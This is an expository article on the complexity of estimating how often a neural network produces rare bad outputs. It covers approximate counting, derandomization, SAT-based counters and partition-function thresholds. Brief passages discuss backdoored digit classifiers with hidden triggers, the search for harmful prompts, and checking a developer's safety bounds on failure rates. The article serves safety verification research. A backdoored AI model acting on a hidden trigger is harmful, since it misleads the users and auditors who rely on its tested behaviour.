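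4. After many trials, multiply the fraction of successes by the total from step 1.

Every solution of the formula has exactly one first true clause, so it produces a success only when that clause is chosen. Here 6 of the 8 combinations of clause and assignment are successes. The estimate therefore approaches 8 × 6/8 = 6 solutions, and p = 6/16.

This is efficient because, with m clauses, at least one combination in m is a success, however rare the solutions are among all assignments. The bound holds because no assignment appears more than m times in the total. For example, if a formula has 100 variables and three clauses that each fix 40 of them, p is at most 3 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². For a standard error of 10%, ordinary sampling would need more than 3 × 10¹³ runs, while Karp and Luby's method needs at most 200 trials.

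*On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) gives the number of trials for a later version by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras as 8(1 + ε)m ln(2/δ)/ε². This is about 9,700 for three clauses, a 10% error and 95% confidence. Researchers are still making such methods faster for applications like network reliability, most recently in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026), whose algorithm evaluates only as much of the formula as necessary and determines during the run when to stop.

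The method works for any union of sets, not only those defined by logical formulas, if we can compute the size of each set, sample from it uniformly and test whether a given point belongs to it. A tester with a complete list of the triggers for catastrophic behaviour could use it if each trigger had a known probability and was easy to sample, but obtaining such a list for a trained network would take most of the effort.

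### Approximating p but not 1 − p

An additive estimate of p is automatically an equally good estimate of 1 − p, but this is not true of multiplicative estimates. The negation of the formula above is

(not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₂ or not x₃),

an "and of ors" formula. Every "and of ors" formula is the negation of an "or of ands" formula in this way. If a network checks an "or of ands" formula, Karp and Luby's method approximates the probability p that it accepts. Approximating the probability 1 − p that it rejects would decide whether an arbitrary "and of ors" formula has a solution, which is NP-hard.

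An estimate of p with small multiplicative error does not always give one of 1 − p. If p is 1 − 10⁻⁹, then 1 is an almost perfect estimate of p, but it implies that 1 − p is zero. So if a model is almost always safe, a guarantee of 1% accuracy on the probability that it behaves safely is nearly useless, and the guarantee has to apply to the probability of disaster instead.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, under widely believed assumptions, no efficient randomized scheme approximates the SHAP scores of "or of ands" formulas, even though Karp and Luby's method approximates their expected predictions. Van den Broeck and colleagues had shown that computing the two exactly is equally hard, up to polynomial factors. A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between expectations, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers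 can turn a small relative error into a large one. The result holds even when every clause has at most two variables and no variable is negated.

### A single threshold unit

Computing p exactly is #P-hard even for the simplest possible network, a single threshold unit with n binary inputs. The problem is equivalent to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which are the subsets of n items with whole-number weights that fit in a bag of capacity T. With weights 3, 5 and 8 and capacity 10, five of the eight subsets fit (the empty set, each item alone, and the first two together). A threshold unit with weights −3, −5 and −8 and threshold −10 fires on exactly these five inputs. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) describes the same problem geometrically, as counting the corners of an n-dimensional cube that lie on one side of a plane.

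There is a simple exact algorithm for small weights. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) writes S(i, j) for the number of sets that use only the first i items and weigh at most j. Such a set either leaves out item i or includes it, so

S(i, j) = S(i − 1, j) + S(i − 1, j − wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of item i (and the last term is 0 if the item is too heavy to fit). Filling in this table takes time proportional to n × T. If the weights have 30 digits, however, the table has some 10³⁰ columns.

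An approximate version needs far fewer entries. As the capacity j increases, S(i, j) rises from 1 to at most 2ⁱ, so we can store only the capacities at which the count has grown by another 0.01%. For 100 items this takes about 700,000 entries, however large T is. Each item adds at most 0.01% of error, because if two numbers are each within a factor F of the truth, so is their sum. After 100 items the total error is about 1%. The algorithm only adds counts, so it avoids the subtraction that spoils the approximation of SHAP scores.

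This approach uses no random choices, which is rare among approximation schemes for #P-complete problems. Jin and colleagues trace the first efficient randomized scheme to Ben Morris and Alistair Sinclair in 1999 and the first deterministic ones to two independent groups in 2010. Their own algorithm is the fastest deterministic one so far and runs in roughly n^2.4/ε^1.4 time. It sorts items by weight and deals them alternately into two groups, which balances the groups about as well as a random division would.

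For a single threshold unit, 1 − p is no harder to approximate than p, because counting the inputs on the other side of the plane is also a knapsack problem. Approximating p within any factor is NP-hard for the formula-checking network, which has only one more layer of threshold units.

### Removing the randomness

The known solution to additive estimation relies on random samples. Nobody has proved that a deterministic algorithm can do the same in polynomial time for every circuit (a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates). Complexity theorists call this task the circuit acceptance probability problem. It is interesting even with a fixed error such as 1/6, according to *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016).

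In an even simpler version of the problem, a circuit with n input bits has either no bad inputs or more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, which is over half. If it has bad inputs, twenty random inputs will all miss them with probability less than one in a million. A deterministic tester that treats the circuit as a black box may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ runs, because the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 inputs it tries could all be good.

For circuits of limited size, however, the tester does not need an exponential number of inputs. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits with a description of 10,000 bits. A list of 10,001 random inputs misses the bad inputs of any given circuit with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰¹, so the chance that it fails for at least one circuit is less than ½. Some list of this length therefore works for all these circuits, and slightly longer random lists almost always work. Constructing such a list efficiently without random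 choices is an open problem. An algorithm that does so is a pseudorandom generator, and researchers call this approach black-box derandomization. In white-box derandomization, the algorithm may examine the circuit whose probability it must estimate. *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016) notes that black-box derandomization implies white-box derandomization, which would remove the need for randomness in efficient algorithms for yes-or-no questions.

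Most complexity theorists expect that this is possible. A proof seems distant, because a deterministic algorithm for the acceptance probability problem would also imply limits on what small circuits can compute, and researchers have tried to prove such limits for decades without success. *Pseudodeterministic Constructions* proves a partial result without unproven assumptions. It gives a randomized algorithm that nearly always returns the same estimate when run again on the same circuit, whereas ordinary sampling would usually give a slightly different answer each time. But the algorithm takes more than polynomial time, its guarantee holds for infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily all, and it works only for most circuits drawn from an efficiently sampled distribution.

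For a single threshold unit, *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) lists several deterministic methods with small additive error, including pseudorandom generators with so few seeds that an algorithm can try them all.

The circuit acceptance probability problem matters for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme because ARC wants to deduce p from a network's weights, which it calls mechanistic estimation. The term has no formal definition, but ARC suggests as a rough guide that a mechanistic method avoids both random and pseudorandom sampling. A deterministic mechanistic estimator would solve the problem if it matched the accuracy of sampling on every network, in comparable time and with no extra information. It would have to use the white-box route, because a method based on a pseudorandom generator still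 relies on a list of inputs being representative of the rest.

ARC illustrates the distinction with a network whose average output is predicted to be 0 by a simple argument, but which outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that the estimator tests. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without further explanation, a mechanistic estimator should output 100/2ⁿ, because it has evaluated only those hundred inputs and has no structural reason to extend the pattern to others. To do better, it needs an explanation of why the output is 1, so ARC gives its estimator an advice string that contains one.

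*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists as an open problem the broad conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure, and suggests Boolean circuits as one setting for testing it. Without advice, the conjecture faces the derandomization problem even when estimates need only be accurate to within 0.01. Random sampling can reach that accuracy with 18,400 runs, but an error of 0.01 is too coarse to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from zero.

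## Approximate counting with an NP oracle

A tester who could always determine whether a bad input exists could also estimate how many there are. Larry Stockmeyer proved a theorem to this effect in 1983, building on a hashing technique of Michael Sipser. In the form that Trevisan (2008) gives in *Notes for Lecture 6*, the theorem covers every counting problem in #P. For any ε > 0, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle outputs a number v that, with high probability, satisfies

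(1 − ε)N ≤ v ≤ (1 + ε)N,

where N is the true count. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. If the inputs are uniform strings of n bits, dividing v by 2ⁿ gives an estimate of p with the same relative error, however small p is. D need not be uniform. If a fast program turns coin flips into inputs, N can count the sequences of coin flips that lead to a bad input.

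Stockmeyer's original algorithm is deterministic but needs a stronger oracle, one for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, according to *Beyond NP*, Fortnow's 2005 survey of Stockmeyer's work. The randomized version does not appear in the 1983 paper, but Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani credited Stockmeyer with the idea, according to *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020).

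### Halving the set of bad inputs

Suppose a network has 40 input bits and 1,000 of its 2⁴⁰ inputs are bad, but the tester doesn't know how many are bad. Then p is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and ordinary sampling would need about 10¹¹ runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of p.

The algorithm adds random parity constraints. Each one fixes whether the number of 1s in a random subset of the 40 input bits must be even or odd. A coin flip for each bit decides whether it belongs to the subset, and one more flip decides between even and odd. Any particular input satisfies the constraint with probability ½, so one constraint leaves about 500 of the bad inputs, two leave about 250, and ten leave about one.

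Deciding whether any bad input satisfies all the constraints so far is a problem in NP, because such an input is a certificate. The tester adds constraints one at a time, queries the oracle after each one, and stops when no bad input satisfies them all. If that happens after m constraints, the tester estimates N as 2ᵐ.

| Parity constraints | Bad inputs expected to survive | Chance that any survives |
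|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | at least 97% |
| 7 | 7.8 | at least 88% |
| 10 | 1.0 | between 49% and 98% |
| 13 | 0.12 | at most 13% |
| 15 | 0.03 | at most 4% |

With probability at least 3/4, the survivors run out after 8 to 13 constraints, which gives an estimate between 256 and 8,192. The median of 25 independent runs falls outside this range with probability below one in 100,000.

Fixing the first ten bits to random values would also leave one bad input on average, but if the bad inputs all began with the same ten bits, either all 1,000 would survive or, far more often, none would. Parity constraints avoid this problem. Two different inputs differ in at least one bit, and a coin flip decides whether that bit is in a constraint's subset, so even if one input passes the constraint, the other still passes with probability only ½. This property, called pairwise independence, keeps the standard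 deviation of the number of survivors below the square root of the mean. The bounds in the table follow from it and hold for any set of 1,000 inputs.

The count is more precise if the algorithm stops adding constraints while many bad inputs still survive. The algorithm in Trevisan's proof queries the oracle on whether more than 48 survive, which is still in NP because a list of 49 survivors is a certificate. Of the 1,000 bad inputs, about 62 survive four constraints and about 31 survive five, so the answer usually changes from yes to no at the fifth constraint. This gives the count to within a factor of 2.

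To reduce the error further, the algorithm uses copies of the network, as in the argument that coarse factors are as hard as fine ones. Seventy copies with separate inputs have 2,800 input bits in total and 1,000⁷⁰ combinations in which every copy gets a bad input. It now takes about 698 constraints to eliminate all of these combinations, instead of ten. An error of three constraints still puts the count off by a factor of eight, but taking the 70th root reduces this to about 3%.

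### How much harder than search?

Approximating p is therefore far easier than computing it exactly, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Trevisan places approximate counting in the third level of the hierarchy, whereas exact counting is at least as hard as every level, by Toda's theorem. Even multiplicative approximation is NP-hard, so some oracle is still necessary.

Adding constraints can only remove survivors, so the tester can use binary search to find how many constraints remove them all. This takes about six queries per run for a 40-bit input, and about log n queries are enough for n variables. *Approximate Model Counting* (2023) proves that no method can do much better, even if the oracle returns a solution instead of just "yes".

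An oracle answers in one step, but a real search algorithm may take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The copying trick is impractical for such an algorithm, because 70 copies turn 40 variables into 2,800. *The Relative Exponential Time Complexity of Approximate Counting Satisfying Assignments* (Traxler, 2012) gives a reduction from approximate counting to satisfiability that keeps the number of variables the same. A faster exponential-time algorithm for finding solutions would therefore also speed up approximate counting.

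However, the search must find a survivor whenever one exists. A team that looks for harmful prompts by trial and error may miss some survivors, so it would stop adding constraints too early and underestimate p. The constraints also make searching harder. Changing a single bit of an input that satisfies all the constraints violates about half of them, so a method that improves a prompt in small steps would keep producing prompts that violate the constraints.

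The theorem also does not address cases where estimation is easier than search. In the SHA-256 example, the hashing algorithm would have to query an oracle about inputs that nobody knows how to find.

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved that an efficient method for approximately counting bad inputs gives one for drawing a bad input approximately uniformly at random, and vice versa, provided that fixing part of the input leaves a problem of the same kind. Formulas and networks meet this condition. Suppose 600 of 1,000 bad inputs begin with 1. A tester who can estimate counts draws a random bad input by setting the first bit to 1 with probability 0.6, then estimating how the bad inputs that begin with the chosen bit divide on the second bit, and so on.

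In the other direction, a tester who can draw random bad inputs finds that about 60% begin with 1. The tester then fixes the first bit to 1, draws from the 600 that remain, and continues until only one input is left. The product of the fractions is about 1/N, so it gives an estimate of N. With an NP oracle, a tester could therefore both estimate p and collect a representative sample of the network's failures.

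### Checking someone else's estimate

A regulator may want to check a developer's claim about p without repeating the work. The difficulty of the check depends on whether the claim is an upper or a lower bound on p.

Suppose someone claims that a network has at least 1,000 bad inputs, and the verifier wants to reject the claim if there are 500 or fewer. The verifier picks three random parity constraints and asks the claimant for bad inputs that satisfy all three. About 125 should satisfy them if there are 1,000 bad inputs, and about 62 if there are 500. The verifier runs the network on each input supplied and accepts the claim if at least 90 different ones are bad. The probability of wrongly rejecting a true claim is below 10%, as is the probability of accepting when there are 500 or fewer bad inputs, and repeating the test reduces both.

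The claimant could list all of 1,000 bad inputs, but the same test also works for a claim of 10¹⁵. It then uses 43 constraints instead of three, and the verifier still examines only about a hundred inputs. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser introduced this kind of protocol in 1986. *Primes via Zeros* (2025) describes a version in which the verifier distinguishes a set with at least 2K members from one with at most K. The version in which many inputs survive the constraints follows an idea in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013). All versions require the claimant, but not the verifier, to be good at searching.

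Safety requires an upper bound on p, which the protocol cannot establish. A developer who claims there are at most 1,000 bad inputs can withhold any beyond that number, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

A better protocol of the same kind is unlikely to exist. The claim that there are no bad inputs is an upper bound of zero, and if a verifier could check every such claim in a fixed number of rounds, every problem in coNP would have a short interactive proof. Fortnow cites a proof by Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. Accepting a rough bound does not help, because adding 100 ignored input bits turns one bad input into 2¹⁰⁰ but leaves a count of zero unchanged, as in the hardness proof for multiplicative error.

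With more rounds of interaction, a verifier can check upper bounds. Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE, including deciding whether a claimed count is correct, has an interactive proof. The number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, and in the known protocols the claimant must be able to count exactly, which is probably much harder than answering NP questions.

The verifier can also use a secret. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) describes a protocol that Lance Fortnow introduced in 1987, in which the verifier holds a random member of the set and the claimant does not know which one. In our example, the verifier could pick three random subsets of the input bits and announce whether the secret bad input has an even or odd number of 1s in each. The claimant must then reply with a list of at most 160 inputs that includes the secret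 one.

If there are 1,000 bad inputs, about 126 match the announcement, so an honest claimant can usually list them all. If there are really 10,000, about 1,250 match, and a list of 160 contains the secret input only about 13% of the time. Leaving bad inputs off the list no longer helps the claimant, because any of them could be the secret one.

The secret, a random bad input, is hard to obtain. Finding one by sampling takes about 1/p runs, a billion in this example, and the claimant cannot supply one because the claimant would then know it. A tester could construct bad inputs of a familiar type, but a claimant who guessed the type could list only inputs of that type, and the bound would not cover other bad inputs.

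Stockmeyer's deterministic algorithm suggests a different kind of evidence. *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (2023) explains that the algorithm looks for a list of hash functions, which sort inputs into cells, such that at least one function puts each bad input in a cell with no other bad input. Each bad input then has its own pair of function and cell, so the number of pairs is an upper bound on the number of bad inputs. A developer could publish such a list, but checking it means ruling out exceptions among all possible inputs, which an auditor with an NP oracle could do in one query.

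Marzari and colleagues bound the proportion of bad inputs to a ReLU network from above by computing a probabilistic lower bound on the proportion of safe inputs and subtracting it from 1. This is useful when a network fails on several per cent of its inputs, but not when p is tiny, because even a small error in the estimate of 1 − p can then be larger than p.

### SAT solvers in place of the oracle

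A SAT solver is a program that finds a satisfying assignment of a logical formula or proves that none exists. Solvers may take exponential time in the worst case, but they handle many formulas with millions of variables. According to *Sparse Hashing*, the intractability of NP discouraged programmers from implementing Stockmeyer's method, and no practical tools for approximate counting existed until the 2000s. The best-known tool today is ApproxMC, which Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013.

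ApproxMC adds parity constraints until the number of surviving solutions falls below a threshold (*Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, 2023). The solver lists the survivors, and ApproxMC doubles their number once for each constraint. If 60 of the bad inputs in our example survive four constraints, the estimate is 60 × 16 = 960. Repeated runs make the result more reliable. Parity constraints that each involve half of the variables are hard for many solvers. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) lists later improvements, including shorter parity constraints and binary search for the right number of constraints.

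Baluta and colleagues built their tool NPAQ on ApproxMC. NPAQ translates a binarized network and a property into a formula, with extra variables for the network's internal units, and counts the distinct input assignments that appear in its solutions. By default, the estimate lies between 56% and 180% of the true count with probability at least 80% (ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2).

The tests of NPAQ used 84 networks with one to three internal layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from census data. NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 counting problems (97.1%) within 24 hours each on a single processor core. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the deepest type of network. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

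For one question about the census data, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time from about 20 minutes to almost nine hours but changed the estimate by only about 3%. The default guarantee therefore seems to overstate the error, at least for the three problems where ε was reduced.

NPAQ's running time did not depend much on the proportion of inputs with the property, which is its main advantage over sampling. But this advantage hardly mattered in the experiments. The sabotaged digit classifiers had 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, far too many to enumerate, but the smallest proportion NPAQ reported for them was 0.15%, which ordinary sampling could estimate to within 10% in about 67,000 runs.

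These tests also show how much the results depend on the input distribution D. One sabotaged network gave the attacker's chosen label to 78% of test images with the hidden trigger, but to only 0.19% of all pixel patterns with the trigger, most of which look like random noise. NPAQ weights all inputs equally, and Baluta and colleagues left other distributions to future work.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made the method faster with a solver that treats each unit of the network as a single constraint instead of translating it into many clauses. They used 960 robustness problems from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark and allowed 5,000 seconds for each. Each problem is to count the small changes to an image that alter its classification.

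| Counting tool | Type of count | Problems solved out of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-BNN (the new version) | approximate | 868 |

The order agrees with the theory, since the exact counter did much worse than the approximate ones. Counting was also harder than searching. The new solver determined whether any bad input existed in at most 75 seconds for every one of the 960 problems, but the counter built on it failed on 92 of them even with 5,000 seconds. The theorem needs only polynomially many queries, but these can still take a long time when each is a hard search with parity constraints added.

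Yang and colleagues also produced certificates for their counts. A certificate records the number of parity constraints and the surviving inputs. A separate program checks these inputs, has the solver generate a proof that no others survive, and passes that proof to a formally verified checker. This worked for 827 problems, compared with 41 for the previous certified method, and it exposed a bug in their solver. A count that passes these checks supports both an upper and a lower bound, as long as the parity constraints were random. This is consistent with the theory of interactive proofs, because a proof that no other inputs survive can be exponentially long in the worst case.

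These gains in speed and reliability came on a 2019 benchmark whose networks have at most about 51,000 parameters. Solvers that only search for bad inputs have handled binarized networks with thousands of units, and Yang and colleagues hope to extend certified counting to large binarized vision and language models. The robustness problems also have small input spaces, with at most about 75 million inputs each. Running the largest network on all 75 million inputs would take roughly four trillion simple operations, which a modern graphics card can perform in under a minute. The hashing method would be most useful where the input space is too large to enumerate and p is too small to estimate by sampling, but neither the robustness problems nor the sabotage tests meet both conditions.

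## Partition functions: where approximation turns from easy to hard

Some counting problems can be approximated efficiently without an oracle, and for a few families of problems mathematicians know exactly where this stops being possible. These families come from statistical physics, where the quantity to estimate is a *partition function*, a weighted sum over all configurations of a system. Counting solutions is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

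### The hard-core model

An independent set of a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The hard-core model, which describes gases whose particles cannot occupy neighbouring sites, picks an independent set I at random with probability proportional to λ^|I|. Here |I| is the number of vertices in I, and λ is a positive number. The partition function is

Z(λ) = Σ λ^|I|,

where the sum runs over all independent sets. A square has the empty set, four single vertices and two opposite pairs, so Z = 1 + 4λ + 2λ². With λ = 1 this is 7, the number of independent sets. With λ = 10 it is 241, and the two pairs account for 200 of that. Raising λ moves the weight towards the largest independent sets, which are NP-hard to find, so one would expect Z to become harder to approximate.

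Z is also the output probability of a simple network. Give the network one input per vertex and one threshold unit per edge, which fires when both ends of the edge are 1. The output unit fires when no edge unit does, so the network accepts exactly the independent sets. If D sets each input to 1 independently with probability λ/(1 + λ), then

p = Z(λ) / (1 + λ)ⁿ.

For the square with λ = 1, p is 7/16. The denominator is easy to compute, so approximating Z within some factor is equivalent to approximating p within that factor. The event can be very rare. For example, connecting every vertex in one group of five to every vertex in another group of five gives a graph with 63 independent sets among its 1,024 vertex subsets. For twenty separate copies of this graph, with 200 inputs in all, p is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.

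The *degree* of a vertex is its number of neighbours. For graphs of maximum degree d, the threshold is

λ_c(d) = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d.

Below this threshold, an efficient algorithm approximates Z to any desired relative accuracy, but above it no efficient algorithm does so for all such graphs unless NP = RP.

| Maximum degree d | λ_c(d) | Chance of a 1 at each input, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
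| 3 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 27% |

Counting independent sets is the case λ = 1, which is below the threshold for d = 5 and above it for d = 6. Approximate counting is therefore easy up to degree 5 and hard from degree 6, while exact counting is #P-hard from degree 3.

### Decay of correlations

The formula for λ_c comes from an infinite tree in which every vertex has d neighbours, one parent and b = d − 1 children. A vertex can be in the independent set ("occupied") only if all its children are empty. If each child, considered with only its own descendants, is occupied with probability q, then the vertex is occupied with probability r, where

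r / (1 − r) = λ(1 − q)ᵇ.

Suppose we set λ = 1, fix the state of every vertex at some large, even distance below the root, and apply this rule level by level. With b = 5, the root is occupied with probability about 42% if the distant vertices are all occupied and about 6% if they are all empty, however far away they are. With b = 4, both probabilities approach 24.5% as the distance grows, so the influence of the distant vertices shrinks to zero, which is called decay of correlations.

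The threshold is where the influence stops dying out. Let q be the probability that the rule leaves unchanged. Differentiating the rule shows that each level multiplies a small deviation from q by −bq, so the deviation shrinks if q < 1/b and grows if q > 1/b. Substituting q = r = 1/b into the rule gives λ = bᵇ/(b − 1)^(b+1), which is λ_c.

Counting independent sets of a tree is easy for any λ. *Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold* (Weitz, 2006) proved that the d-regular tree is the worst case for correlations, since on every graph of maximum degree d they decay at least as fast as on that tree. Weitz's algorithm uses this result in three steps.

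1. The empty set has weight 1, so its probability is 1/Z. Write this probability as a product: the chance that vertex 1 is empty, times the chance that vertex 2 is empty given that vertex 1 is, and so on. Conditioning on an empty vertex just deletes it from the graph.
2. To compute one of these factors, unfold the graph into a tree of all paths that start at the vertex and never revisit one. When a path closes a cycle, end it with a leaf that a fixed rule makes occupied or empty. The root of this tree is occupied with exactly the same probability as the original vertex.
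3. The full tree may be exponentially large, so cut it at a depth proportional to log n and work upwards from the cut. Decay of correlations keeps the error small whatever values one assumes at the cut.

A triangle with vertices r, v and w illustrates the second step. With λ = 1 it has four independent sets, one of which contains r, so the probability that r is occupied should be 1/4. The tree has two branches, r–v–w–r and r–w–v–r. The rule in University of Washington's *Approximate Counting and Mixing Time of Markov Chains* sets the final r to occupied in the first branch and empty in the second. In the first branch, w must be empty, so v is occupied with probability 1/2. In the second, v is occupied with probability 1/2, so w is occupied with probability 1/3. The odds for the root are (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, which is a probability of 1/4.

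Weitz's algorithm makes no random choices, but it can be extremely slow near the threshold. His bound on the running time is roughly n to the power 1 + (ln b)/α, where influence shrinks by a factor of e^(−α) per level. For d = 5 and λ = 1, influence eventually shrinks by only about 2% per level, so the exponent is about 71.

### Fast sampling

A much simpler method is a random process called Glauber dynamics. It starts with the empty set and repeatedly picks a vertex at random. If the vertex has an occupied neighbour, it stays empty. Otherwise, it becomes occupied with probability λ/(1 + λ) and empty with probability 1/(1 + λ). In the long run this produces independent sets with the right probabilities, and random samples yield an estimate of Z by the argument of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani. The hard part is proving that the process gets close to those probabilities quickly, or "mixes" rapidly.

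Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model*, proved that it mixes in polynomial time for every λ below the threshold. They define the influence of vertex i on vertex j as

Pr[j is occupied | i is occupied] − Pr[j is occupied | i is empty].

These influences form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the vertices depend on one another. The eigenvalue is 0 if the vertices are independent, and n − 1 if the random set is either the first half of the vertices or the second half, each with probability 1/2. *Spectral independence* means that the eigenvalue stays bounded as n grows, even after one fixes the states of any of the vertices. Anari and colleagues showed that this property implies rapid mixing, and that the hard-core model has it below the threshold. Later proofs lowered the bound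 on the mixing time to order n log n at any fixed relative distance below the threshold, which is far smaller than n⁷¹ for large graphs.

### Hardness above the threshold

Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Mark Jerrum had raised the possibility that λ_c was also the limit of efficient approximation, writing "One might even rashly conjecture (though we shall not do so)", as quoted in *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Sly (2010) gave the first proof in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, using long-range influence as a building block for a reduction.

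The building block is a random graph with two equal sides and edges only between them. Above the threshold, a random independent set in this graph almost always has many more vertices on one side than the other, and each side is about equally likely to have more. The block therefore has two states, depending on which side has more. To encode another graph H, the reduction replaces each vertex of H with a block and, for each edge of H, connects the left sides of its two blocks to each other, and likewise the right sides. Two connected blocks then have more weight in opposite states than in the same state, so a typical independent set puts as many connected pairs as possible in opposite states. Such a set gives a solution to MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting the vertices of H into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Sly left a few vertices of each block with one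 neighbour fewer than the rest, so that the connecting edges do not raise any degree above d.

Sly's theorem covers values of λ just above λ_c, as well as the case λ = 1 and d = 6, where the proof is computer-assisted. Sly and Sun (2012), in *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, extended it to every λ above the threshold, as Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda did independently. Sly and Sun also proved that for each such λ and d, it is NP-hard to approximate Z even within a factor of e^(cn), for some constant c > 0. This is close to the strongest possible result, because a fixed guess also achieves a factor exponential in n. Z always lies between 1 and (1 + λ)ⁿ, so guessing (1 + λ)^(n/2) is always correct within a factor of (1 + λ)^(n/2).

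For a graph of a given size, the change from easy to hard is gradual. Chen and colleagues proved that Glauber dynamics still mixes in polynomial time exactly at λ_c. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) shows that if λ exceeds λ_c by a small fraction δ, the worst-case mixing time is exponential in nδ²/d, apart from polynomial factors. For a fixed degree, the mixing time therefore remains polynomial as long as δ is at most of order √(log n / n), which is about 0.4% for a million vertices, up to a constant. Whether another method could do much better is an open question, but Ju and colleagues proved that a method with a substantially smaller exponent would give a correspondingly faster algorithm for satisfiability.

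### The Ising model and the permanent

A phase transition can make Glauber dynamics too slow to be useful without making the problem hard. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, gives each vertex of a graph a spin of +1 or −1. The weight of a configuration is the product of e^(βst) over all edges, where s and t are the spins at the two ends. Neighbouring spins tend to differ if β is negative (antiferromagnetic) and to match if it is positive (ferromagnetic).

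The antiferromagnetic model behaves like the hard-core model. With no external field, approximating Z is easy when (d − 1) tanh|β| is below 1 and NP-hard when it is above 1. In the ferromagnetic model, Glauber dynamics can become exponentially slow past the same point, because almost all spins agree and the process rarely crosses from mostly +1 to mostly −1. But Jerrum and Sinclair's 1993 algorithm approximates Z efficiently for every positive β, although computing Z exactly is #P-hard. They rewrote Z as a sum over sets of edges, which a random process can sample without getting stuck.

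Sly points out that the heaviest configurations of the ferromagnetic model are trivial to find, because all their spins are equal. In the hard-core model with large λ, the heaviest configurations are the largest independent sets. Finding some configuration is not enough to make approximation easy, since the empty set is always an independent set.

The *permanent* is another quantity that is #P-hard to compute and easy to approximate. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum, over every way of choosing n entries with one in each row and one in each column, of the product of the chosen entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products, and these signs make a fast algorithm possible. Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is #P-hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s.

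If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs and a 1 means that the worker can do the job, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a suitable job. This makes it a rare-output problem, since with 20 workers and only two suitable assignments, a random assignment succeeds with probability 2/20!, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Jerrum, Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized approximation in 2001. Their algorithm starts from a matrix of 1s, whose permanent is n!, and gradually shrinks the entries that should be 0. At each stage it samples assignments to estimate how much the permanent has decreased. It works for all matrices without negative entries. With negative entries, large terms can cancel, and even approximating the permanent within a constant factor is #P-hard in the worst case.

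### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The partition functions closest to neural networks are those of restricted Boltzmann machines, which researchers once used to train deep networks layer by layer. Each machine has n visible units x and m hidden units h, all equal to 1 or −1. Without bias terms, a configuration has weight exp(hᵀAx), where A is the matrix of connection weights. The probability of a visible pattern x is the total weight of the configurations that contain it, divided by the partition function Z. The numerator is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent once x is fixed.

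Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* that Z is hard even to approximate. For any constant K, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates Z within a factor of e^(Kn) unless P = NP, even with only n hidden units. The same is true of the probability of a given pattern. They also proved that unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can construct a sampler whose distribution is close to the machine's.

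Their proof depends on the heaviest configuration. Let M be the largest value of hᵀAx. With n hidden units there are 4ⁿ configurations, so Z lies between e^M and 4ⁿe^M, and

M ≤ ln Z ≤ M + 1.39n.

Noga Alon and Assaf Naor showed that approximating M within some fixed factor slightly above 1 is NP-hard. If M is much larger than n, the term 1.39n hardly matters, so a good estimate of ln Z is also a good estimate of M. Long and Servedio therefore need a bound on the weights that grows faster than n. They suggest that machines used in practice may work well because their weights are smaller.

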